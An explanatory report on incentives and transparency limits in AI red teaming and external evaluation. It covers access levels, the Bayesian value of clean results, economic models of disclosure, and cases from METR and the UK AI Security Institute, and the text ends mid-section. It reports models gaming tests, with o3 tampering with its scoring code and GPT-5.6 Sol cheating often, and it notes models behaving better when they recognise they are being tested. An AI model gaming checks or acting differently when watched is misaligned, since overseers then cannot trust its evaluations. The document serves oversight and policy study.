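# Incentives and transparency limits in AI red teaming and external risk identification

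## What are red teaming and external risk identification, and who carries them out?

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, to find its flaws. External risk identification is the discovery of risks by people outside the developer (the company that trained the system), whether the developer hired them, invited them or has had no contact with them. The two overlap a good deal. Large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use both, and they cite the results as evidence that a new model is safe enough to release. They also mostly decide who does the testing, what the testers examine and how much of the outcome the public hears, so the value of the evidence depends on incentives as well as technique.

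CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term "red teaming" to military war games in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams" (CSET, 2025). Cybersecurity specialists then borrowed it for exercises in which skilled hackers imitate an attacker and try to break into a particular network. People in AI use the term more loosely. Typically, testers receive a list of things the model must not do and prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy, until it does one of them. But people also say "red teaming" when they only mean finding out what a model can do. Participants in a CSET workshop in December 2024 acknowledged that the practice had no agreed best methods.

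It helps to distinguish red teaming from capability evaluation and safeguard testing. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not the ability is wanted. For example, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures models' abilities in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. Safeguard testing checks whether the safeguards around a dangerous ability work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given government testers in Britain and the United States several versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen prompts and answers, so that the testers could look for ways past them.

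An audit checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard or law. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, looking at the company's method, test results and description of the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts this review among the first audits but places it on the lowest of four proposed levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing in their full sense, with deep access to a whole company, did not yet exist.

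These activities can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A capability evaluation may show that the model has a dangerous ability, while a safeguard test shows that its filters withstand every attack tried. An auditor might then find that the company ran fewer tests than its safety policy required.

All of them depend on somebody having already thought of the danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During identification, people list what could go wrong, along with its source, its consequences and the controls already in place. People are unlikely to design a test for a hazard that is missing from the list, which is one reason to have outsiders with other expertise help write it.

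### First, second and third parties

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by a working group that advised the state's governor, contains the most quoted classification of testers by their distance from the developer. The developer does first-party testing, its contractors do second-party testing, and people free of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with it do third-party testing. The report lists three advantages of third parties: thousands of people are willing to do such work, far more than any company employs; they bring backgrounds that developers' staff lack; and they are independent.

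Companies and journalists use "third-party" much more loosely, for any evaluator that is a separate organisation from the developer. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluations almost always take place under confidential contracts that the developer and the evaluator negotiate case by case. Under the Californian definition, many well-known "third-party" evaluators are therefore closer to second parties, even when the developer doesn't pay them, because a contract can restrict what a tester may say as effectively as a fee can.

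The label "third-party" doesn't show how independent an evaluator is or how much access it had, and there is a trade-off between the two. A researcher who has no agreement with the developer is independent but usually sees only what a paying customer sees. To examine an unreleased model, an evaluator needs the developer's permission, which comes with terms. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want the public to know how much time and access each outside evaluator had, whether the developer paid, and whether the evaluator was free to disclose its findings.

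### One test, six decisions

SecureBio's examination of Astra is a convenient test to follow, because SecureBio published the conditions under which it worked.

Developers settle much of the scope before testing begins, in their safety frameworks, the published policies that name the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. CSET points out that a company organising a red-teaming exercise is in effect predicting how its model might affect the world, and that this prediction determines which scenarios the testers try. External work that uses non-public information has concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. An evaluator can also have a say in the scope, though perhaps mainly in what to leave out, as when SecureBio narrowed its own assessment in the Astra case.

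The developer normally chooses the tester. Evaluators can decline, and they have to choose among requests because the field is small (a few dozen organisations worldwide, by one estimate NPR reported). But they cannot decide on their own to test a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Some developers do not name the evaluators they pick. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, often mentions external assessments without saying who carried them out, according to Brundage and colleagues.

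The developer also decides which version of the model the tester may use, what the tester may know about it, and how much time the tester has. OpenAI and SecureBio had agreed on five business days, but SecureBio received four. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions for evaluators, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and catch obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, build tools around the model or repeat a run that went wrong.

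Control over the report is more divided. The developer writes the system card, which presents a model's test results and safeguards at release, and decides how much of an outside evaluator's work to include. The evaluator can publish its own account if the contract allows. The missing day is public knowledge only because SecureBio did so.

Finally, the developer uses the findings to decide whether to release the model, and it makes this decision alone unless a law requires otherwise. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards against misuse. Third parties may confirm or supplement either stage "where appropriate". Ideally, the developer fixes the problems found and tests the model again, repeating this as needed. An evaluator who thinks the fixes are insufficient can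 tell the company, and perhaps the public, but cannot veto the release.

The developer therefore has more power in nearly all of the six decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He is a critic of the companies, but nothing in the Astra case contradicts his claim.

### Levels of access

Access is the most technical of the six decisions. The table lists the main levels of access, largely following Charnock and colleagues. A tester may have several of them at once.

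| What the tester gets | What it makes possible | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Testing the product as customers meet it | Abilities that filters and refusals hide; anything before release |
| Pre-release version | Finding a danger while the developer can still act on it | Whether the released model will be the same one |
| Version without safeguards | Telling "cannot" from "will not", and so estimating how dangerous the model could become if someone broke its safeguards | How well the safeguards of the finished product work |
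| The model's written reasoning | Noticing when a poor score comes from refusal or deliberate underperformance | Whether the text reflects how the model really reached its answer |
| Internal records | Comparing outside results with the developer's own tests, training data and known weaknesses | Whatever the developer has left out |

When a tester asks a public model for help growing a dangerous pathogen and it refuses, the tester can't tell whether the model cannot help because it lacks the knowledge, or will not help because it was trained to refuse. In the second case, a clever attacker might still extract the knowledge. Testers can find out directly whether the model has the knowledge by using a version without safeguards, which developers call "helpful-only".

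What companies share of their internal records with outside evaluators ranges from a complete set of test transcripts to a bare assurance. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR had to take it on trust.

Evaluators' access to a model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access lets the evaluator also inspect the model's internal calculations and its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Grey-box access falls between the two. Authors draw these boundaries differently. Charnock and colleagues count the written reasoning and the helpful-only version as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put the reasoning under grey-box and the helpful-only version in a separate category, "outside-the-box", with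 documents and training data. A system card that mentions only "black-box access" could therefore describe two different tests. As far as Charnock and colleagues could establish, by January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a model whose weights its developer keeps private. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's.

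### Finding a flaw and proving its absence

According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. A tester who gets a model to write working instructions for a weapon has shown that the flaw exists, while a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The worst behaviour that testers observe is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the system can do.

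Testers can miss harmful answers that the public later encounters. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000. If testers try 1,000 prompts drawn at random, the chance that they see no harmful answer is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{1{,}000}$, or about 90 per cent. If the public then sends a million similar prompts, the model will give about 100 harmful answers.

How much a clean report should reassure a reader depends on $d$, the probability that the test would detect a serious flaw if there were one. If we assume for simplicity that a safe model always passes, then by Bayes' rule a clean report multiplies the odds that the model is safe by $1/(1-d)$. The test just described has a $d$ of roughly 0.1, so a reader who thought the model had a 50 per cent chance of being safe should move to about 53 per cent after a clean result. With a $d$ of 0.9, the same reader should move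 to about 91 per cent, even though the two reports may be identical. The value of $d$ depends on the scope, the tester, the access and the time. The developer mostly sets these, and system cards often describe them only sketchily.

The model of random prompts is too simple. Good red teamers search where they expect weakness, so 1,000 of their attempts may be worth far more than 1,000 random ones, or worth nothing if the flaw lies somewhere none of them thought to look. This makes $d$ hard to estimate, even for the testers. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that because of this "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe that nobody is watching or controlling them. If he is right, more prompts of the same kind will not raise $d$ much.

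Clean results do have value. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, thinks they already provide fairly strong evidence against one specific worry, that present models game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal of their own. But a clean result is only as informative as the test that produced it, and a reader who knows nothing about the test should give the result very little weight.

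### The parties and their incentives

A perverse incentive rewards people for working against the purpose of an arrangement. Safety testing creates one, because running a weak test can produce as favourable a report as making the model safe, and generally costs less. It takes evidence to show whether anyone acts on this incentive, and the answer may differ between the groups involved.

Developers train the models, run or commission most of the tests, and earn money once a model is on the market. Deployers, the organisations that use someone else's model in their own products or work, often lack the expertise to test it themselves and rely on what the developer tells them. Evaluators need the developer's cooperation now and will need it again for the next model. The developer's employees may know about a bad result or a shortened test long before outsiders do, but they depend on the company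 for their living. Governments can require tests and also run them through public institutes. Nine countries and the European Union coordinate their methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which published its guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026.

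## Why might a company gain from not testing or not telling?

A company gains from skipping a test when the test costs more than the company expects it to save. This can happen even when the test would be well worth its cost to society, because the company pays for the whole test but bears only part of the harm from a missed flaw. It doesn't require any dishonesty. A small model with invented numbers shows how it happens.

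### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release an AI model, and a test would cost 20 (in thousands of dollars, say). The model has a serious flaw with probability 0.1. The flaw would cost 100 to fix before release and would do 1,000 in harm if released unfixed. The company bears a fifth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people bear the rest. For simplicity, the test always finds the flaw and the repair always works.

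If the company releases the model untested, its expected cost is 0.1 × 200 = 20. If it tests and fixes what it finds, it pays 20 for the test and an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 for repairs, or 30 in total, so it doesn't test. The expected cost to society as a whole is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for the untested release and 30 for the tested one.

The company would fix the flaw if someone pointed it out for free, because fixing it costs 100 and leaving it costs the company 200. But testing for it isn't worthwhile, because the test costs 20 and saves the company only 10 on average.

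Now suppose a law requires the company to publish every flaw it finds, and publishing a flaw costs it 60 in lost sales. Testing then costs 20 + 0.1 × (100 + 60) = 36, while releasing the model untested still costs 20. A disclosure duty alone therefore weakens the incentive to test, because a company can avoid finding flaws it would have to publish by not testing. If the law also imposes a penalty of 30 for releasing an untested model, not testing costs 50, so the company tests.

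| Situation (invented numbers) | Cost of releasing untested | Cost of testing and fixing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, no duties | 20 | 30 | Release untested |
| Company, duty to publish flaws found | 20 | 36 | Release untested |
| Company, duty to publish and penalty for not testing | 50 | 36 | Test |
| Society | 100 | 30 | Test |

More generally, let $t$ be the cost of the test, $p$ the probability of a flaw, $H$ the harm, $s$ the company's share of it, $F$ the cost of the fix, $L$ the sales lost through publication and $R$ the penalty for releasing untested. The company tests if

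$$t < p\,(sH - F - L) + R.$$

With no penalty and no duty to publish, the company would gain from testing only if it had to bear more than 30 per cent of the harm. The duty to publish would raise that threshold to 36 per cent.

The penalty works only if the people who impose it can tell a real test from a token one. Suppose a token test costs 2 and finds the flaw one time in ten. If it satisfies the law, the company's expected cost is 2 + 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 20 = 21.6, far below the 36 it would face with a thorough test. Society's expected cost is 93. Legal testing requirements for ordinary products can be narrow. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010, *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*).

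### Why buyers might punish silence

In the worked example, nobody reacts when the company says nothing. According to a well-known argument in economics, buyers should react strongly. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes, each holding between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says "at least six", a buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty. So any seller with apples in the box does best to announce the exact number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again.

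If what economists call unravelling happened in AI, no disclosure law would be necessary. Developers with good test results would publish them, and customers would assume the worst of those that didn't. The best of the remaining developers would then publish too, until only the very worst were silent.

But the assumptions are strong. In Grossman's model, the seller knows the quality of the product, buyers know that he knows, making a statement costs nothing, buyers can check it afterwards for free, and they reason correctly about his motives. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can hide any of them but falsify none. In his model, the buyer can, in effect, verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". Readers of a system card cannot verify that claim because, as Brundage and colleagues note, public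 information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld its negative findings.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports his most favourable data up to that limit and leaves out the rest. The buyer assumes that whatever is missing is no better than the worst item he was shown, but he never learns how bad it is. Something similar may happen to a customer who reads only the headline results of a long system card.

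The unravelling argument fails more seriously when buyers cannot tell whether the firm has any information to hide. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In the version of his theory that later economists adopted, the manager only sometimes has private information, investors cannot observe whether he has it, and disclosure is truthful and free. A manager with bad news can then stay silent, because investors cannot distinguish him from a manager with no news.

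Grossman's boxes can show how much this matters. Suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely and that only a fraction $\lambda$ of sellers have counted theirs. Let $x$ be the number that buyers expect in a silent seller's box. Sellers who have counted more than $x$ announce it, and the rest say nothing, so $x$ must equal the average over everyone who is silent:

$$x = \frac{(1-\lambda)\cdot 50 + \lambda\cdot\frac{x}{100}\cdot\frac{x}{2}}{(1-\lambda) + \lambda\cdot\frac{x}{100}}.$$

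If half the sellers have counted, $x$ is about 41, so a seller who knows that his box holds only five apples can sell it as if it held 41. If nine in ten have counted, $x$ falls to about 24. It reaches zero, Grossman's result, only when all of them have counted. Dye later found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that a firm also withholds less when investors are more likely to learn whether it has information. For AI, this suggests that even a list of the tests a developer ran, without their results, would make bad results harder to hide.

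People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports a laboratory game in which a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or stayed silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it. Senders nearly always revealed the highest numbers, but some hid middling ones and earned more by doing so, because receivers who heard nothing guessed too high.

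The receivers improved when they got immediate feedback after every round, and senders then moved towards revealing all but the worst numbers. With only aggregate feedback, receivers learned much more slowly, and if players also kept the same role throughout, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. AI customers are more like the players with poor feedback, since an undisclosed weakness may take months to appear or may harm only other people.

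### How a disclosure duty affects the decision to test

Making companies disclose what they know can help buyers tell ignorance from concealment, but it can also discourage testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) models a seller who can test his product at no cost, and finds that he fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Without a disclosure duty, buyers don't believe a seller who claims not to know his product's quality, because he could have tested it for free and hidden the result. He may as well test and publish. With an enforced duty, buyers take his silence as evidence that he doesn't know and treat his product as average, so he can safely choose not to test.

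Thorough AI tests cost money, so Polinsky and Shavell's model fits them more closely. In it, many firms each sell a different product that will do some unknown amount of harm $h$ to its buyers. A firm can learn $h$ by paying a cost that differs from firm to firm, and it can prove what it has learned. Buyers know how harm is distributed across products, but not whether a particular firm has investigated its own. The authorities can find out, at least sometimes, because they can compel testimony, but they don't regulate testing itself. At first, the model assumes that firms aren't liable for harm.

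Let $\pi(h)$ be a firm's profit when buyers expect harm $h$, and let $f(h)$ be the probability density of $h$. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers expect some level of harm $h_N$ from a silent firm. A firm that has tested publishes any result better than $h_N$ and hides the others, so the test is worth

$$\int_0^{h_N}\bigl[\pi(h)-\pi(h_N)\bigr]f(h)\,dh.$$

When disclosure is mandatory, the firm must publish even bad results, and the test is worth only $E[\pi(h)]-\pi(E[h])$, the average profit with information minus the profit without it. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this is always less than the test is worth under voluntary disclosure, partly because the firm can no longer hide bad results. The duty to disclose also makes not testing more attractive, because buyers stop suspecting silent firms of hiding something.

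In their model, testing still has value under the duty because a firm that knows the risk can adjust its price to it. Likewise, in the worked example, the test still saves the company 4 under the duty to publish, down from 10.

A duty to disclose test results can make society better or worse off. It tells buyers about bad results and spares firms that have no results from being suspected of hiding them, but it also leads fewer firms to test, so fewer good results come out. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for when one effect outweighs the other. They show that, with a straight-line demand curve, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society, so firms would test too little even with the duty in place.

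Two simplifications limit how well this model applies to AI. First, firms in the model cannot repair a product after learning that it is dangerous. AI developers often can, so discouraging tests is worse than in the model, because society loses a possible repair as well as some information. Second, the victims in the model are the buyers, who therefore want to know the risk. If an AI system helps someone build a weapon, most of the victims will never have been customers, and even strong suspicion among customers will not make the developer bear the harm to those victims.

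Both points favour combining a disclosure duty with a testing duty. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they think regulators know too little to do so. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a firm that risks a fine if it is caught withholding results. In the model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also makes the firm search less, and the best policy does not always eliminate selective reporting.

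### Safety thresholds, lawsuits and rivals

For an AI developer, the "repair" may be a set of safeguards that its own safety framework requires once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. The developer might have to protect the model's weights better, add filters or restrict who may use the model. These measures cost money, and some drive customers away. If the framework requires them only after a positive finding, not testing avoids their cost, just as it avoids the repair cost of 100 in the example.

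A framework can reverse this incentive by treating a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. An untested release would then cost the company the full 100 for safeguards, against 30 for testing and adding them only if necessary, so the company would want to test. However, it would also want the test to rule out the danger, and it has considerable influence over the test's design. *Test Design*, a paper on sellers who choose what information to generate and reveal, finds in its model that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market and that a planner could improve the information by raising the standard for a pass. The public learns from a pass that an AI model is below a threshold, but not how close it came.

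Knowing about a hazard can cost a company money in a lawsuit, because internal test records may later show a court what the company knew and when. Polinsky and Shavell cite press reports on liability for nondisclosure, including one from 2006 about papers showing that Guidant, a maker of medical devices, had considered warning doctors of hazards.

Suppose the repair in the worked example removes only three-quarters of the harm, leaving 250. A company that never tested still bears a fifth of the full harm, or 200. A company that tested and found the flaw pays 100 for the repair, plus another 150 if its own records lead courts to charge it three-fifths of the remaining harm. Its total is then 250, so testing has left it 50 worse off, and it would turn down even a free test.

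Whether liability has this effect depends on how the law treats ignorance. If courts treat failure to test as negligence in itself, liability works like the penalty of 30. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was. If it paid for all the harm, an untested release in the original example would cost it 100 and testing would cost it 30. But a company can pay only what its assets and insurance cover, so after a real catastrophe it would pay for much less than the full harm.

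Polinsky and Shavell find that ordinary negligence rules leave their main result unchanged. Firms take the care that courts require, avoid liability, and face the same choice about disclosure as before. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) study lawsuits over the failure to disclose bad news. They find that the threat of such suits crowds out announcements of good news, but that a stricter legal environment can still be an efficient way to get information to investors. Their study concerns what firms tell the market, though, and a firm that discloses more of what it knows may still choose to investigate less.

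Competition adds the cost of delay to the cost of repair. Suppose that fixing the flaw takes two months, in which a rival releases first and takes customers worth 150. The repair now costs 250 in total, while releasing the flawed model would cost the company 200. The company would release the model even if it knew about the flaw, so the test has no value to it. Much of the extra cost would disappear if the rival also had to wait, so a company might sincerely favour a common rule while refusing to act alone.

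Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In version 3.0 of its safety framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). This is good evidence that competition affects what a developer promises to do about a danger, but not that Anthropic tests less. Anthropic might even test more, since it has less reason to avoid a bad finding that no longer forces a pause. But such a finding may also do less to keep the public safe.

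### What pushes the other way

Brundage and colleagues want much stricter outside scrutiny, but they accept that many leading developers invest substantially in safety and security. The worked example leaves out several reasons why developers might do so. The two choices in the example also differ by only 10, so a modest extra cost of not testing would change the decision.

The simplest reason to test is that early repairs are cheaper. Suppose users always discover the flaw after release. The company must then pay 150 to fix it, on top of its 200 share of the harm, and it loses the 60 in sales because the flaw is public. Releasing untested costs 0.1 × (200 + 150 + 60) = 41, while testing under a duty to publish costs 36, so the company tests even without a penalty. This suggests that a disclosure duty mainly discourages the search for flaws that might otherwise stay hidden. Developers have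 good commercial reasons to look for a fault that will annoy thousands of users in the first week, but weaker ones to look for a rare ability that only a skilled criminal would exploit.

Concern for reputation also gives companies more reason to fix visible flaws than hidden ones. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) starts from a model by the economists Klein and Leffler, in which sellers keep quality high because they expect to profit from future sales. A developer with many future models to sell has a lot to lose from a scandal. But it risks those sales only if customers eventually find out about the poor quality and trace it to the developer, and tracing is hard if the model was only one of several tools an attacker used.

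Rivals can help expose a flaw. In *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, Plambeck and Taylor (2015) point out that firms have a motive to test each other's products, because proof of a violation may get a competitor's product blocked from sale. They conclude that a regulator can rely on rivals' testing, and test only to verify their evidence, in industries with a moderate number of competitors that have strong brands and high quality. The leading AI developers seem to fit that description fairly well. However, the scheme needs a product standard whose violation a rival can prove, and rivals can normally test a model only after its release, with the safeguards on.

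Business customers are better placed than the receivers in the laboratory game. Before signing a large contract, a bank or hospital can ask whether the developer ran a particular test and make the answer a condition of the sale, so it no longer has to guess whether a silent developer skipped the test or is hiding the result. Insurers could do the same and charge more for an untested model, so that the company would pay for some of the risk before any harm occurred. Their influence is uncertain for now, because an insurer that has excluded AI risks from its policies has little reason to ask how well anyone tested for them. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests about such exclusions.

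Employees may want safe products for their own sake, and the people who understand the tests best are hard to replace. In the original example, losing one such researcher would cost the company 150, so a one-in-ten chance of that loss adds 15 to the expected cost of releasing untested, which makes testing cheaper. This only works if the researchers learn that the company skipped the test and are prepared to leave over it. Employees who own shares in the company also have a financial reason to want an early release.

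## Do developers narrow or hurry their tests?

Developers do release models after narrow, short or incomplete outside tests, and several of them have acknowledged it in their own documents. It is much harder to establish why. A developer can weaken a test in three ways: by leaving out certain risks or systems, by giving testers too little time or access, or by having them test a version other than the one it releases. If the three are independent, the probability $d$ that a test detects a serious flaw is

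$$d = c \times q \times v.$$

$c$ is the probability that the flaw falls within the scope of the test, $v$ is the probability that it was already present in the version tested, and $q$ is the probability that the testers find it if both are true. Suppose, for illustration, that $c$ and $v are both 0.8 and $q$ is 0.7. None of these probabilities is alarmingly low, but $d$ is only about 0.45. By the rule given earlier, a clean result would raise a reader's confidence in the model's safety from 50 per cent to only about 64 per cent.

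### Risks and systems left out

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, an early study of what red-teaming exercises covered, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises on systems that included OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They also surveyed the research literature, analysed public comments to NIST, the American standards agency, and held a workshop with experts. They found the six cases through news stories and public reports, so the sample reflects what companies chose to disclose.

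The six exercises differed in almost every respect. Some organisers ran a single round, while others used the first results to decide where to look next. Some looked for threats to national security and others for "harmful" behaviour in general. The testers were hand-picked specialists, crowds of paid workers or volunteers, or other language models. Specialists usually had looser time limits and sometimes got a version of the model without safeguards. Crowds worked under tighter time limits through an ordinary interface, and some members kept returning to whichever risk produced harmful answers most easily. More difficult risks could therefore go untested even though nobody had excluded them. Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour for only three of the six exercises, and for one of these they released all 38,961 attacks.

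Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Their evidence is stronger for inconsistency than for theatre, since tests for bioweapons knowledge and offensive jokes should differ. But the inconsistency makes it easy to run a weak exercise and still call it red teaming.

The closest newer comparison is a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute asked companies about outside testing of a specific model before release. The table shows the answers from OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

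| Before release | Zhipu AI | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests for the dangers it prioritised | Yes, testers not named | No | Yes, by two governments and three private evaluators |
| Fullest access for any tester | Filters switched off | None | Version without safety training or filters |
| Longest continuous access | Over three weeks | None | Over two weeks |
| Limits on queries | None | None applicable | Higher than for customers, but capped |

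These are the companies' own descriptions. Zhipu added that it *intended* to share its model with evaluators, which seems inconsistent with its "yes" and makes its generous terms hard to check. xAI's answer is the clearest case of omission, though it covers only outside tests and doesn't show what xAI's own staff did.

Developers can also leave a system out of testing by relying on results from a similar one. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it generally treated the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power applied to each answer. It tested Pro separately where it thought the difference might matter. On one set of questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make biological weapons, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent, while Pro scored 81.67 per cent. OpenAI already classed the model's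 biological capability as "High" and applied the corresponding safeguards, so the gap changed little here, but it could matter a great deal for a model near a threshold.

Developers sometimes leave out tests for technical reasons. OpenAI, for example, ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in a test of attacks on websites because it had trouble getting the rest to work on its systems. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers test for a typical adult user and so miss harms to children and older people. They cite a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. They blame both commercial pressure and the limited experience of red teams made up mostly of adult technical professionals. The incidents they collect support the claim that tests miss such harms, but don't show that any company excluded children from its tests to save money,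 since a team that never thought of children would have left the same gap.

### What the safety frameworks promise

A developer that skips an outside test usually breaks no promise. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) provides for third-party evaluation of dangerous capabilities only if a release warrants deeper testing and the evaluation is "available and feasible", and OpenAI decides whether both conditions hold. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework makes outside evaluation optional, for when the company wants more evidence of how close a model is to a danger threshold.

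Anthropic's wording was firmer in one respect. Before the February 2026 rewrite, its policy committed the company to seeking input from outside experts while it designed and carried out its assessments. But an expert could give such input without ever using the model, for example by commenting on a list of questions.

Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" therefore leave open whether an outside test takes place, who runs it, how long it lasts and which version it covers. None of these three documents sets a minimum number of days or requires outsiders to check the final version. Some of this flexibility is reasonable, because if a company promised unconditionally to have a particular institute test every model, a backlog at the institute could block a release indefinitely. A company could avoid this problem by promising either to commission the test or to explain publicly why it hadn't. That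 promise would be a small burden unless the explanation was embarrassing.

### Time and access, from o3 to GPT-5.6

METR said in April 2025 that it had little time to test o3 and o4-mini, two models OpenAI released that month. OpenAI wrote in the models' system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days", that METR examined earlier versions of the models, and that OpenAI shared some of its internal results to help METR interpret its own. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the evaluation lasted three weeks, which matches OpenAI's figure if OpenAI was counting working days.

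In that time, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1 per cent of its attempts at tasks. In 5 of 24 runs of one programming task, it successfully tampered with the code that scored its work. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but could not rule this out from the model's outputs alone. A proper check would probably have required seeing the model's internal reasoning, so a few more days with the same access might not have settled the question.

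Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report from the same month that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers were given six months with GPT-4 but now sometimes had less than a week. One current tester called the change "reckless". OpenAI told the newspaper that automation had made its evaluations more efficient.

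This is a fair answer for existing tests, since a computer can run thousands of stored questions overnight. But short deadlines usually rule out designing new tests, as Charnock and colleagues argue. The comparison with GPT-4 also makes the past look somewhat better than it was. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and METR reported on its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. At that pace, a six-month test would finish after the model had been replaced. Developers choose the pace, but testers also carry over much of what they learned from the previous model.

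METR's access improved considerably after o3. For GPT-5 in August 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might mislead (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final version, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and information about incidents inside OpenAI (METR, 2026).

Better access showed METR how unreliable its main measurement was, which was useful, but METR still could not measure the model's ability reliably. It estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours)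 if it discarded those attempts. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

Access can widen for a well-known evaluator such as METR while other evaluators have less time than before. Some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that they now had days where they once had weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. The day that SecureBio lost from its five-day test of Astra, described earlier, fits this pattern.

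A limit on computing power can weaken a test as much as a limit on time. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined GPT-5.5's hacking abilities, it let the model use up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) in each attempt at a simulated network attack. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further than the model did in AISI's test.

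### The safeguards of GPT-5.5

AISI's work on GPT-5.5 is the best-documented case of a developer releasing a version of its safeguards that an outside tester had been unable to check. OpenAI published the model's system card on 23 April 2026. OpenAI had given AISI a version representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer requests, so that AISI could test the model's hacking abilities and the safeguards meant to keep criminals from using them.

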